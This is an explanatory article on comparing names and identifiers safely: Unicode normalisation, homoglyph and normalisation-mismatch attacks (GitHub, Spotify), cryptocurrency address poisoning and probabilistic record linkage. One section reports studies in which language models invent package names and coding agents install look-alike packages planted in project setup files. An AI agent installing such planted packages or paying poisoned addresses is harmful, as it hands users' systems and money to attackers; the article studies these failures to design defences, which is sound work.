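*Preparation, Enforcement, and Comparison of Internationalized Strings Representing Usernames and Passwords* (Saint-Andre and Melnikov, 2017) applies the framework to usernames. In its main version, software converts full-width characters to ordinary ones, changes letters to lower case, and applies NFC. Two usernames match only if the results are identical byte for byte. This version treats "fußball" and "fussball" as different usernames. It rejects "henryⅣ", whose last character is a single Roman numeral, and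 "user¹". If it converted the superscript instead, an attacker could register "user¹" and pass for "user1".

The username rules aren't meant for company names, which contain spaces and punctuation. But the same approach suits account numbers and supplier numbers. Genuine ones shouldn't contain superscripts, so a check that rejects any that do will rarely reject a genuine one.

### Differences that remain

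The Cyrillic letter а (U+0430) looks like the Latin a (U+0061), but neither case folding nor any of the four Unicode normalization forms turns one into the other. Unicode encodes characters rather than shapes. Latin B and Greek Β look alike in most fonts, but their lower-case forms are b and β, so correct case conversion would be impossible if they shared a code point. Saint-Andre and Blanchet don't map look-alikes to each other either, because whether two characters look alike depends on the font. Attackers exploit look-alikes, but in a plain comparison a stray Cyrillic letter only stops the names from matching.

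Invisible characters can also cause matching errors. A soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line, remains in all four Unicode normalization forms, so a name copied from a web page may fail to match one that looks identical. NFKC_Casefold removes such characters. However, the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" differ only by an invisible character that keeps two letters from joining, so removing it makes the words identical.

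Unicode normalisation also doesn't treat ü and ue as equivalent, though they can be in German. According to an early IETF draft on preparing strings, people sometimes treat "Aepfel" and "Äpfel" (apples) as equivalent in German, but this may not hold in other languages. A Spanish supplier called Agüero would become "agueero" under the German rule, while a bank that can't print the dots would probably write "Aguero". The rule also has to convert ü to ue and not the reverse, which would turn Manuel into "Manül".

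Deleting every character outside a to z turns any name in Chinese characters into an empty string, so all of those names match each other. Saint-Andre and Melnikov require software to check for an empty result after applying their rules, and any record check could do the same.

### Rules for particular fields

The international standard for phone numbers is E.164, which allows at most 15 digits, starting with the country code. People usually write a plus sign in front. A Berlin number that starts with 030 drops the zero and starts with +49 30 instead. The software needs the number's country, because 030 is also the area code of Utrecht in the Netherlands. It also needs that country's rules, because Italian landline numbers keep their zero.

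Dates have an obvious standard form, year-month-day, but converting a date to it requires knowing the order of the day and month in the original. "03/04/2026" is 3 April in most of Europe and 4 March in the United States. A date is ambiguous in this way whenever the day is 12 or less and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days a year, or 36 per cent. The fault is easy to miss in testing because the other 64 per cent of dates are unambiguous.

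Written amounts can be ambiguous because countries use the comma and the point differently. "4.800" means four thousand eight hundred in Germany and four point eight in Britain. A safe canonical form is a whole number of the smallest currency unit together with a currency code, such as 480,000 euro cents. But the agent has usually interpreted the amount before the check runs. If it misreads "4.800" and proposes a payment of 4.8, the tool call contains a valid number, so the check needs a second source for the amount, such as the purchase order, to catch the mistake.

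Postal addresses are much harder to standardize. Software can expand "Str." to "Straße" with some confidence, but "St" may be Street or Saint, and "St John's St" contains both. Flat numbers and building names appear in different places or not at all. Where an official address file exists, it is better to look up each address and compare identifiers. Great Britain, for example, has a Unique Property Reference Number for each addressable property.

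The part of an email address after the @ sign is not case-sensitive. Whether two versions of the part before it refer to the same mailbox depends on the receiving mail server. Nearly all servers ignore case there. Gmail also ignores dots in its users' addresses, but other providers may not, so a check should remove dots only from addresses at providers that ignore them.

It is safer to standardize the legal form in a company name than to remove it, even though people often leave it out. For example, a check can convert "Limited" to "Ltd" and "Gesellschaft mit beschränkter Haftung" to "GmbH". Rules that look reasonable individually become riskier when combined. If a check drops accents and legal forms, "Müller GmbH" becomes "muller" and matches Muller Ltd, an unrelated British firm, but not the real supplier, Mueller GmbH. If it writes ü as ue and removes legal forms and the word "Holding",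 it finds the supplier but also accepts the supplier's parent company.

Personal names are hardest to standardise when they cross scripts. Arabic normally omits short vowels, so anyone writing محمد in Latin letters has to supply them, and Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed are all common. The Chinese name 張偉 is Zhang Wei in pinyin and Chang Wei in the older Wade–Giles system, but Chang Wei is also the pinyin for a different name, 常偉. Converting every Chang to Zhang would match the two spellings of 張偉 but also confuse it with 常偉. Using pinyin consistently still loses information, because 章偉 is Zhang Wei too. Comparing the original characters avoids this loss if both the trusted record and the document include them, although Unicode normalisation does not match 張 with its simplified form, 张.

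Every rule in this table merges some things that are different:

| Rule | Joins correctly | Also merges |
|---|---|---|
| Write ü as ue | Müller and Mueller, for one supplier | unrelated firms called Müller GmbH and Mueller GmbH |
| Convert phones to E.164, drop extensions | a Berlin number with and without +49 | two employees behind one switchboard |
| Read every date day first | 3.4.2026 and 03/04/2026 from German suppliers | 3 April and an American supplier's 4 March |
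| Delete commas and points in amounts | 4.800 and 4,800 | 4,800 and 48.00 |
| Drop flat numbers | an address with and without "Flat 1" | Flat 1 and Flat 2 |
| Ignore dots before the @ | two spellings of one Gmail address | dan.abrams and dana.brams at another provider |
| Strip legal forms | Müller and Müller GmbH | Müller GmbH and Müller AG |
| Convert Chinese names to pinyin | 张偉 and 張偉 | 張偉 and 章偉 |

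A company can check for such mergers before it adopts a rule by running the rule over its vendor file and listing the entries that end up with the same form. Saint-Andre and Melnikov recommend a similar check to operators who are changing their username rules. An operator may find accounts named "HENRYIV" and "HENRYⅣ", which the older rules treated as equal, and may have to disable one. The company's check only covers suppliers already on file, so it would miss a new supplier whose name takes the same form as an existing supplier's.

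### Which fields need scoring

Normalisation alone is enough to compare phone numbers, dates, amounts and email addresses if the software has the right context: the country for a phone number, the order of day and month for a date, the number format and currency for an amount, and the mail provider's rules for an email address. Account numbers mostly need only their spaces removed. All these fields have formal rules for what counts as the same value. When a comparison fails, the likely cause is missing context, which a more sophisticated comparison wouldn't supply. If the context is unavailable, the check should request it rather than guess. A correct match shows that the values agree, but not that the records refer to the same person, since two people can share a phone number.

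Company names and personal names need scoring, as do postal addresses when there is no official file to look them up in, because no set of rules can join every spelling of the same entity and still keep different entities apart. Normalisation is still worth doing first, because it easily removes trivial differences. The check then has to weigh how well the names agree together with other evidence. For these fields, the claim that matching is the bottleneck remains plausible.

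## Attacks through look-alike characters and mismatched normalisation

Differences in spelling are usually innocent, but an attacker can choose a value that makes the comparison go wrong. Two strings may look the same to the person who approves an action although the software treats them as different. A normalisation rule may make two strings equal although they belong to different people. The check and the program that carries out the action may also normalise the value differently, so that the program acts on a different value from the one the check approved. Some attackers instead plant a wrong value where the agent looks things up.

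### Strings that look the same

Suppose the company has corrected its vendor file, which now lists the supplier as "Müller GmbH". A fraudster sends an invoice from "Müllеr GmbH", in which the second vowel is a Cyrillic е (U+0435). Engineers call such look-alikes confusables, or homoglyphs if they are single characters. An exact comparison with the vendor file correctly finds no match. The danger is that the software then passes the case to an employee, who sees what looks like the supplier's name, assumes the mismatch is trivial, and approves the payment.

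Careful reviewers miss such changes too. Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode' Security Issue* quotes Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, on a proposed change in which a contributor had replaced one ordinary letter with a look-alike. Human reviewers missed the substitution, and automated tests did not detect it. The project then added an automatic scan of every file. This works well for curl because nearly all its files contain only ASCII, the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and symbols. The same scan would constantly flag entries in a vendor file with names from a dozen countries.

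The problem first became widely known through internet domain names. Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described it as the homograph attack in 2002, after registering a version of microsoft.com with a Russian c and o. In 2017 Xudong Zheng registered a name made entirely of Cyrillic letters, which Chrome and Firefox displayed as apple.com. These names could fool only people reading the address bar, because the domain name system stores non-ASCII names in an ASCII code that starts with "xn--" and so keeps them distinct from the real ones.

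### The skeleton algorithm

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard 39, defines a test for confusable strings. The software turns each string into a "skeleton", and two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The test uses a data file that assigns look-alike characters a common prototype. The file contains about 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*.

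For example, a forged "Müller" could have a digit 1 in place of the first l, an invisible soft hyphen after the 1, and a Cyrillic е in place of the Latin e.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Forged name | M, ü, 1, soft hyphen, l, Cyrillic е, r |
| 1. Convert to NFD, which splits letters from their accents | M, u, two dots, 1, soft hyphen, l, Cyrillic е, r |
| 2. Remove invisible characters | M, u, two dots, 1, l, Cyrillic е, r |
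| 3. Replace each character with its prototype | M, u, two dots, l, l, e, r |
| 4. Convert to NFD again | no change here |

The genuine name has the same skeleton, so the two are confusable. Step 4 matters only if a prototype contains characters that NFD would split or reorder.

Like equality of canonical forms, this relation is transitive. The Unicode Consortium considered measuring how close two characters look, but that would take more computing and better data. It accepts that the simpler test sometimes matches characters that readers can tell apart. For instance, the dotless ı and the ordinary i count as confusable because they look the same under an accent. The data also replaces m with rn, which is sensible in small print but gives the German towns of Homburg and Hornburg the same skeleton, as it does two firms called Stem GmbH and Stern GmbH.

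A check should therefore never accept a payee just because the skeletons match, and the Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalise identifiers. They are useful for flagging suspicious names. If the proposed name equals an entry in the vendor file under the ordinary rules, the check continues. If it doesn't, but has the same skeleton as an entry, the check should stop the payment and show the employee which characters differ. An honest supplier rarely types a Cyrillic е in the middle of a German name, so a look-alike character is much stronger evidence of fraud than a misspelling.

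### Mixed scripts, text direction and other limits

Another test needs no vendor file. Unicode records the scripts in which people use each character, and the software takes the intersection of these sets over the whole string. If nothing is left, the string mixes scripts. The Latin letters in "Müllеr" and the Cyrillic е have no script in common, so the test catches the forgery. (Japanese normally combines several scripts, and the standard makes an allowance for this.)

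Digits are compatible with every script, so "Mü1ler" passes if the digit is the only change. An all-Cyrillic string also passes, such as the standard's example "ѕсоре", which looks like the English word "scope". The Bengali digit four (৪) looks like an 8, so an employee may read 8 in an account number where a program reads 4. The standard has a separate test for numbers that mix digit systems.

Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, and software rearranges the characters when it displays them, so two strings with their characters in different orders can look the same. In one of the standard's examples, the first string is A, 1, < and a Hebrew letter, and the second is a Greek alpha, a similar Hebrew letter, > and 1. On a left-to-right line, the second string's digit moves to the left of the Hebrew letter and its > flips to <, so both strings appear as A1< followed by a Hebrew letter. On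 a right-to-left line they look different. The full algorithm puts the characters into display order before computing the skeleton, so the check has to know the direction of the text on the approval screen.

The data maps single characters, so it misses sequences that look identical even though their individual characters don't. For example, people can type the Tamil word *shri* with either of two quite different first letters, and both versions look the same on some common platforms. Resemblance also depends on the reader, as well as the font. The data changes between Unicode versions, so a company that stores skeletons has to recompute them after each update.

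Combining the skeleton test with other normalisation also requires care. paultendo found 31 characters that the confusables data and NFKC map to different characters. For example, the long s (ſ) looks like an f, so its prototype in the confusables data is f, but NFKC turns it into s. For these characters, software that applies NFKC first will get a different skeleton from software that follows the standard.

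### When normalisation makes different values equal

An exact comparison distinguishes look-alike values that a person may confuse. Normalisation can create the opposite problem, by making two values match that any careful person would tell apart.

John Gracey found such a flaw in GitHub, the code-sharing site. Eriksen's *Hacking Unicode Like a Boss* dates the disclosure to 28 November 2019, and Gracey describes the attack in *Hacking GitHub's Auth with Unicode's Turkish Dotless 'I'*. Suppose a GitHub user had registered the address mike@example.org. An attacker could get the mailbox mıke@example.org, with a dotless ı, and enter that address in GitHub's "forgot password" form. GitHub would normalise the address, find Mike's account, and create a link for setting a new password. It would then send the link to the address entered in the form, which belonged to the attacker.

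GitHub compared the normalised address but sent the password reset to the original one. The fix required the address that starts a reset to be the same as the one in the database. The attack required a mail provider that allows look-alike letters before the @ sign, and GitHub's own mail server refused them after it. CNCF TAG Security's *GitHub delivered password resets to wrong addresses* lists no known attacks.

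Gracey blames conversion to lower case, but normally only conversion to upper case merges ı with i. GitHub mentions only normalisation to "standard character sets", so the exact rule is unclear. Conversion to lower case can also cause collisions, for example by turning the kelvin sign (K, U+212A) into an ordinary k.

Django, a widely used framework for building websites in Python, had nearly the same flaw. Its password-reset form searched for accounts without regard to case and sent the link to the address that the visitor had typed. Django released the repair in December 2019 without its usual week's notice to users, because the GitHub disclosure had already made the method public. The repair had two parts:

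- After the database search, Django now compares the two addresses again in its own code, using a procedure that the Unicode Consortium recommends.
- Django now sends the link to the address in the database instead of the one in the form.

The second change gives more protection. The new comparison applies NFKC and then case folding, so it distinguishes ı from i but still treats weiß@example.org and weiss@example.org as equal. Even if these mailboxes belong to different people, the link goes to the account's owner, so the worst result is an unexpected email.

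The attack needed both a comparison that was too loose and a later step that used the unverified string, so fixing either fault stops it. The same applies to payments. If a check finds the supplier through the canonical form of its name but then passes on the agent's own spelling, the payment program has to match that spelling to a supplier again.

### When two steps normalise differently

In 2013, Spotify described an attack from some years earlier. A user wrote on the company's support forum that he and a friend could take over any account. The forum's manager dared him to take over the manager's account, and within minutes that account had a new playlist and a new password.

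Spotify allowed nearly any Unicode character in usernames, and it converted each name to a canonical form so that "BigBird" and "bigbird" could not be separate accounts. To take over the account "bigbird", the attacker registered as "ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ", written in small raised capitals:

| Attacker's action | Name after Spotify's normalisation | Account affected |
|---|---|---|
| Registers ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ | BIGBIRD, after one pass | a new account, since the name is free |
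| Requests a password reset | BIGBIRD, after one pass | the attacker's, so the link goes to the attacker's email address |
| Uses the link to set a password | bigbird, after two passes | the victim's |

The function wasn't idempotent because, as in the "Acme™" example, it changed letters to lower case before it converted the raised capitals. Spotify's code relied on an extra pass having no effect, and different parts of the system applied different numbers of passes.

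Spotify prepared usernames with a published method, implemented in the open-source library Twisted. The method was idempotent only for characters in Unicode 3.2, and the raised capitals were added later. Under Python 2.4, the library reported an error when given a newer character. Python 2.5 changed one of the modules that the library relied on, and the library stopped reporting the error. A routine upgrade had therefore introduced the vulnerability, although neither Spotify nor Twisted had changed the relevant code.

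Spotify first suspended registration, then reopened it only for names already in canonical form, which would also have excluded "BigBird". The final repair ran the function twice and rejected a name if the second pass changed it. Replacing the function would have been difficult because several databases used the canonical names. The malformed names left behind made the handful of hijacked accounts easy to find.

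These cases suggest a general condition. Let *f* be the normalisation in the check and *g* the one that the executing program applies, whether on purpose or not. If the check approves a value *x* because it matches a trusted entry *r*, the approval is safe only if

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*r*) implies *g*(*x*) = *g*(*r*).

GitHub broke this condition because its lookup merged ı and i while the mail system kept them apart. Some checks approve a value because it does *not* match, for example a new username or a payee who must not be on a list of blocked firms. Here the requirement is the other way round:

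*g*(*x*) = *g*(*r*) implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*r*).

Normalising a name twice should give the same result as normalising it once. Spotify's username system broke this rule, so a new name differed from "bigbird" after one pass but matched it after two. A payment check could fail similarly if an agent writes a blocked firm's name in full-width letters. The check would find no match on its list, and the bank's software would then convert the letters to ordinary ones and pay the firm.

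If both programs use exactly the same function, both conditions hold. But the check and the payment program often come from different suppliers, and as Spotify found, even a single company's copy of a function can change when the company updates something else. It is safer to normalise once, reject the result if normalising it again would change it, and otherwise pass it on.

### Wrong values that the record contains

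Address poisoning is a fraud on cryptocurrency users in which a payment can go to the thief even though every character of the address matches an entry in the record. An address on the Ethereum blockchain has 40 hexadecimal digits. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that wallets often show only the first and last few, and that users rely on those. The attacker generates an address with the same beginning and end as one the victim has paid, then gets it into the victim's transaction history, where the victim later copies it by mistake.

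Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe three ways to get a look-alike address into a victim's transaction history. The attacker can send the victim a tiny amount from the look-alike address, or record a transfer in a counterfeit currency for the same amount as the victim's original transfer. Many token programs also let anyone record a transfer of zero from somebody else's account, so the attacker can create an entry in which the victim appears to have paid the look-alike address before.

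The researchers scanned two blockchains, Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain, from July 2022 to June 2024. After each payment in one of the main dollar-linked currencies, they searched roughly the next 20 minutes for suspicious transfers involving an address with the same first three and last four digits as the real recipient's. They counted an attack as successful if the victim then sent genuine money to the look-alike address. They found 270 million attempts against 17 million victims. Only 6,633 payments went to attackers, about one for every 40,000 attempts, but the losses came to at least 83.8 million dollars. The true figure is higher, because the scan left out most currencies and so missed one well-known theft of about 68 million dollars.

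The detector seems reliable. It found 97.2 per cent of the look-alikes and raised no false alarms on a set of addresses that other researchers had labelled, after 45 wrong labels were removed. Blockaid's *Address Poisoning* gives a much higher success rate for attacks, about one in 200 since January 2025. Blockaid sells protection against such attacks, and the gap is so large that the two counts probably measure different things.

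Look-alike addresses are cheap to make. Attackers can't choose an address directly, so they generate random ones until one fits. To match *d* digits of any one of *r* target addresses takes about

16^*d* / *r*

attempts. With a million targets, a 14-digit match needs about 72 billion attempts, or less than two days on one server, which Tsuchiya and colleagues price at roughly 43 dollars. Against a single chosen victim, the seven digits that a short display might show take about ten minutes at the same speed. One group produced a match of 20 digits, probably with graphics cards. Closer matches help when several attackers compete for the same victim, but otherwise the researchers found no strong link between similarity and success.

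The victims in this study were wallet users, so the study doesn't measure how often AI agents would make the same mistake. An agent can easily compare all 40 digits. But if it is told to pay "the same address as last time" and copies the address from the latest outgoing transfer in the history, it may copy the planted one. A record check that uses this history as its trusted record would then find the address and approve the payment. The check fails because strangers can write to the history, and more accurate matching wouldn't help because the address being paid is identical to the one on record.

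### Package names that models invent

Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there under an unused name. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker who learns of such a name can publish malicious code under it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, extracted the names of the packages that each piece needed, partly by asking the model again, and compared them with lists of everything on PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7 per cent were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The rate averaged 5.2 per cent for the commercial models and 21.7 per cent for the open ones.

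Attackers need names that come up repeatedly. The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43 per cent of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39 per cent it never appeared again. An attacker can therefore find many reliable targets by asking the models.

The rates have since fallen for open models but not for commercial ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five frontier models from 2026 and found that 3.6 to 5.0 per cent of package mentions were invented. All five models invented 104 of the same names. Within six months, someone had registered about 1 per cent of the invented names. At least 23 names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and after the tests someone registered another and used it to host malware.

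Checking a package name against the registry catches an invented package only until someone registers that name. Once an attacker has done so, the lookup succeeds. Measuring how close the name is to a real one doesn't help much either. In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, only 13.4 per cent of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package name, and nearly half were at least six edits away.

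The same research also included an ordinary matching error. An earlier version of *The Range Shrinks* listed 127 names as inventions shared by all five models, but the researchers later found that 26 of them were correct. In those cases, the models had given the name a program uses to import the code, which can differ from the package's name in the registry. The check had treated the two names as referring to different things, so it reported correct answers as inventions.

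Attackers can also plant a look-alike name where the agent will read it. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents on small projects whose setup files contained altered package names, ten for each kind of alteration. The agents installed only one of the blatant misspellings in a project's instructions, such as "nmupy" for numpy, and none of the names with swapped letters in a configuration file. But every name with a missing or changed separator, such as "azurecore" for azure-core, was installed by at least one agent configuration. When typing errors came with a harmless-sounding explanation, agents installed nine of the ten names.

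Separators are exactly what many matching rules remove. PyPI itself treats azure-core and azure_core as one package, but azurecore without a separator is a different name. A check that deletes all punctuation would approve it as a spelling of azure-core, and the installer would then ask for something else. This is the GitHub fault again, with a check that merges more than the executing program does. (PyPI refuses some new names that are too similar to existing ones, which may keep an attacker from registering this one. A company's private registry might not have such a rule.)

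### What the defences cost

For planted values, the best defence is a record that outsiders can't write to, such as an address book or a list of approved packages. Someone has to maintain it and confirm each new entry through another channel. Spracklen and colleagues call lists of known good packages a "blunt and reactive approach" because they need constant updating. They preferred to make models invent fewer names. Further training on valid answers cut one model's rate of invented names from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent. Giving the model a list of relevant real packages with each request avoided retraining but reduced the rate only to 12.2 per cent.

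Tsuchiya and colleagues list several remedies for look-alike addresses in cryptocurrency. Wallets can show more digits of each address or warn about look-alikes. Replacing addresses with readable names would help people, but it would also bring back the tricks fraudsters play with domain names. Developers considered banning zero-value transfers from other people's accounts but decided against it because existing programs depend on them.

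Defences against look-alike characters mostly burden people whose names aren't in plain Latin letters. The strictest level in the Unicode standard allows only ASCII, which would reject "Müller". Spotify decided against an ASCII-only rule because it had customers all over the world. The second level allows a single script. The third also allows Latin letters alongside Japanese, Chinese or Korean, and the fourth allows them alongside most other common scripts, but not Cyrillic or Greek, because these have the most look-alikes. A Bulgarian or Greek company that combines its local name with a Latin brand would fail at all four levels, although such names aren't unusual.

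Some languages also need invisible characters. In the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka", the first word looks wrong without an invisible joiner. Since version 15.0, the standard's general profile for identifiers has excluded such joiners. The Unicode Consortium recommends that systems meant for natural spelling allow them, but only where they change how the text looks. The skeleton algorithm removes them everywhere, so it treats the Persian words for "alone" and "bodies" as confusable.

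Testing whether a name *could* be mistaken for one in another script is especially unfair because, according to the Consortium, the test will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. For example, the Bulgarian word "Роса" (dew) looks like the Latin "Poca". A record check can instead compare the name's skeleton with those of the entries in the vendor file. A supplier called "Роса" then causes an alarm only if the company also deals with a "Poca".

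When an alarm goes off, the Consortium suggests treating it as one of several factors in deciding whether to warn the user. For new registrations, it proposes a "soft no", which the applicant can appeal with more information. In a payment system, that could mean asking the supplier for a company number before adding it to the vendor file. The supplier would then prove its identity once, instead of having each invoice stopped.

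## Probabilistic matching: scoring the evidence that two records agree

When no fixed rule can settle whether two names refer to the same entity, a check can also compare other fields, such as the town, date of birth or telephone number. It can give each agreement and disagreement a numerical weight and add up the weights. Statisticians developed this method, called probabilistic matching, to join census files and health records. The software first selects the records that could match and then scores them.

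### Choosing which records to compare

Statistical offices usually match whole files against each other, and two files of 100,000 records each form 10 billion pairs. Fellegi and Sunter, whose *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) set out the standard model, considered this too many for even the fastest computers of the time. The usual solution is blocking, in which the software compares two records only if they share some value, such as a phonetic code for the surname, and treats every other pair as a non-match.

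Blocking loses some true matches. *String Comparator Metrics and Enhanced Decision Rules in the Fellegi-Sunter Model* (Winkler, 1990) describes matching people from a rehearsal for the US census with people from a follow-up survey. The program compared two records only if they came from the same neighbourhood and their surnames began with the same letter. In St Louis, about 400 of the 10,291 true matches had surnames with different first letters, so the program never scored them. Later steps can't recover such a pair, because it has no score to compare with a threshold. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) notes that errors in the blocking stage carry over to the matching stage. The loss is also hard to notice in a record check. The software reports that it found no such customer, and an agent may then create a second file for the same person.

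The usual remedy is to use several blocking rules and compare any pair that satisfies at least one, as Splink, a free matching program from the UK's Ministry of Justice, does. The ministry's guide *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* gives an example with two rules: same first name and date of birth, or same email address. These rules miss a true match only if the email address is wrong or missing and the first name or date of birth is too. The guide recommends about 3 to 10 rules. Rules that match on common values need checking because they can produce a very large number of pairs. For example, 10,000 people in London with the initial J would produce nearly 50 million.

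A record check needs far fewer comparisons, because it compares one proposed payee with each entry in the file. A vendor file with 5,000 suppliers requires 5,000 comparisons, and a laptop can handle about 20 million in one Splink job, so the check can compare them all. But it can miss true matches if it reaches the trusted record through a search function that returns only the first ten results, or only names that begin with the same letters. Such a function is also a blocking rule, although its developer probably never tested how many true matches it loses.

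### Comparing two names

The simplest string comparator is the edit distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. MARTHA and MARHTA are two edits apart, since both the T and the H are in the wrong place. Some versions count a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit.

The Jaro-Winkler comparator, which the US Census Bureau uses for names, gives a score between 0 and 1 instead. For MARTHA and MARHTA the calculation goes like this:

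1. Count the common characters, *c*. Two equal letters count as common if their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer string, minus one. For six letters the limit is two positions, so all six letters are common and *c* = 6.
2. Count the transpositions, *t*. The software goes through the common letters of both strings in order and counts the places where they differ. There are two (T against H, and H against T), and half of that gives *t* = 1.
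3. Calculate the Jaro score from *c*, *t* and the lengths of the strings: *J* = ⅓ (*c*/6 + *c*/6 + (*c* − *t*)/*c*) = ⅓ (1 + 1 + 5/6) = 0.944.
4. Add Winkler's bonus for a shared beginning of *p* letters, where *p* is at most 4. Here *p* = 3, so the final score is *J* + 0.1 *p* (1 − *J*) = 0.944 + 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.961.

The bonus reflects an older study of typing errors, which found the fewest errors at the start of a word.

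Comparators like this find many matches that an exact comparison misses. Porter and Winkler's *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System* (1997) describes a US census survey in which almost 20 per cent of last names and 25 per cent of first names differed by at least one character between records of the same person. Exact comparison would have missed more than 30 per cent of the true matches.

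But a high score doesn't mean that two names refer to the same person or firm. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "Robert" and "Roberta", which score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob" score 0.50. "Taylor & Son" and "Taylor & Sons", the two firms that Companies House confused, score 0.98. For "Müller GmbH" on the invoice, the supplier Mueller GmbH scores 0.89, its parent Müller Holding GmbH 0.88 and the unrelated Muller Ltd 0.74. The first two scores are too close for a threshold to separate them reliably. If the software first normalises the names by writing ü as ue, the supplier scores 1 and the parent 0.89, so most of the gap between them comes from normalisation.

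Splink therefore uses similarity as one piece of evidence among several. It sorts each comparison into a few levels and estimates a separate weight for each. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), a simulation of Germany's planned census from administrative registers, sets the boundaries for names at Jaro-Winkler scores of 0.9 and 0.7. The simulation uses Splink because the German statistical office does.

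### The weights of Fellegi and Sunter

According to LIMSWiki's *Record linkage*, Howard Newcombe laid the foundations of the probabilistic method in 1959, when he gave more weight to agreement on rare values than on common ones. Ten years later, Fellegi and Sunter turned the idea into a theory. Splink still uses their model. According to *The Illusion of an Automated German Census*, this model generally performs best when researchers compare linkage methods.

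The model has two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees if the two records refer to the same person.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees if they refer to different people.

The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes *m* as largely a measure of data quality and *u* as "a measure of coincidence". Typing errors and house moves lower *m*. A field with few possible values, such as sex, has a high *u* because two different people often have the same value.

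Agreement on a field adds a match weight of log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. Each unit of weight doubles the odds that the records match.

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes to change a customer's delivery address. The request gives a surname, a town and a year of birth, and the company has 10,000 customers:

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
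|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.9 | 0.01 | +6.49 | −3.31 |
| Town | 0.8 | 0.05 | +4.00 | −2.25 |
| Birth year | 0.95 | 0.02 | +5.57 | −4.29 |

Before the software compares anything, each customer has a chance of 1 in 10,000 of being the right one. The prior odds are therefore 1 to 9,999, which is a weight of −13.29. If all three fields agree, the total is

−13.29 + 6.49 + 4.00 + 5.57 ≈ 2.8.

A total weight *W* corresponds to a probability of 2^*W* / (1 + 2^*W*), which here is about 87 per cent. If the towns differ but the other two fields agree, the total falls to about −3.5 and the probability to 8 per cent.

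A record that agrees on all three fields has only an 87 per cent chance of being the right customer's, because a stranger's record can also agree on all three. This happens with probability 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000, for each stranger, and there are 9,999 strangers in the database, so on average 0.1 of them agree completely. The right customer's record agrees completely with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684, because records contain errors and people move. The share of complete agreements that are correct is 0.684 / (0.684 + 0.1), which is again 87 per cent.

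The probability therefore depends heavily on the size of the database. With a million customers, about ten strangers would agree on all three fields, and the probability would drop to 6 per cent. It also depends on how likely the person is to be in the database. If half of the requests came from people who aren't, the original 87 per cent would fall to 77. Some software leaves the prior out. Health Samurai, which makes a record-matching product called MDMbox, warns users that the product's score omits it and should be used only for ranking. In the example, a score without the prior would exceed 99.99 per cent.

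The model also scores each pair separately. If two customers both agree with a record on all three fields, each gets 87 per cent, although at most one can be the right match. Census software deals with this by allowing each record to match at most one other. In Porter and Winkler's example, a family of four appears in two files. Comparing each person in one file with each person in the other gives sixteen pairs. The procedure keeps four, such as father with father and mother with mother, and drops the other twelve.

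Better string comparison mainly helps to find matches that errors would otherwise hide, while false matches usually come from comparing too few fields. If the software recognised every spelling of the right surname, town and birth year, each *m* would rise to 1, and the probability of a match after full agreement would rise from 87 to 91 per cent. Adding a telephone number with an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.0001 would raise it above 99.99 per cent. With only a surname to compare, even a perfect comparison leaves the probability at 1 per cent, because about a hundred other customers have the same name.

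This is awkward for agents, because a payment call may contain only a name and an amount. The Ministry of Justice's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* advises against using Splink on a table that contains only company names, and suggests adding fields such as sector, turnover and telephone number. A developer can also check in advance which entries in the trusted record are too sparse to match. The Ministry of Justice's *Specifying and estimating a linkage model* does this by comparing each record with itself. A record that scores below the threshold even against itself can never match anything. In the sample data, 1.3 per cent of records failed this test at a threshold of about 98.6 per cent.

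### Two thresholds and a review band

Fellegi and Sunter use two thresholds to divide pairs into three groups. The software accepts pairs above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends those in between, the review band, to a person.

To set the thresholds, the user first chooses two acceptable error rates: the share of non-matching pairs that the software may accept, and the share of matching pairs that it may reject. The software then ranks all possible patterns of agreement by how much more likely each is for a match than for a non-match. It accepts patterns from the top of the list until it has used up the first error rate, and rejects patterns from the bottom until it has used up the second. With three fields there are eight patterns, and these are the top four:

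| Fields that agree | Share of true matches | Share of non-matches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 68.4% | 0.001% | 68,400 |
| Surname and birth year | 17.1% | 0.019% | 900 |
| Town and birth year | 7.6% | 0.099% | 77 |
| Surname and town | 3.6% | 0.049% | 73 |

Suppose the company accepts the first pattern, reviews the second and rejects the rest. The software finds 68.4 per cent of the right customers automatically, sends 17.1 per cent to a person and misses 14.5 per cent. It accepts only one non-matching pair in 100,000, but each search involves 9,999 such pairs, so on average it accepts one wrong customer in every ten searches. The reviewer sees about two wrong customers per search.

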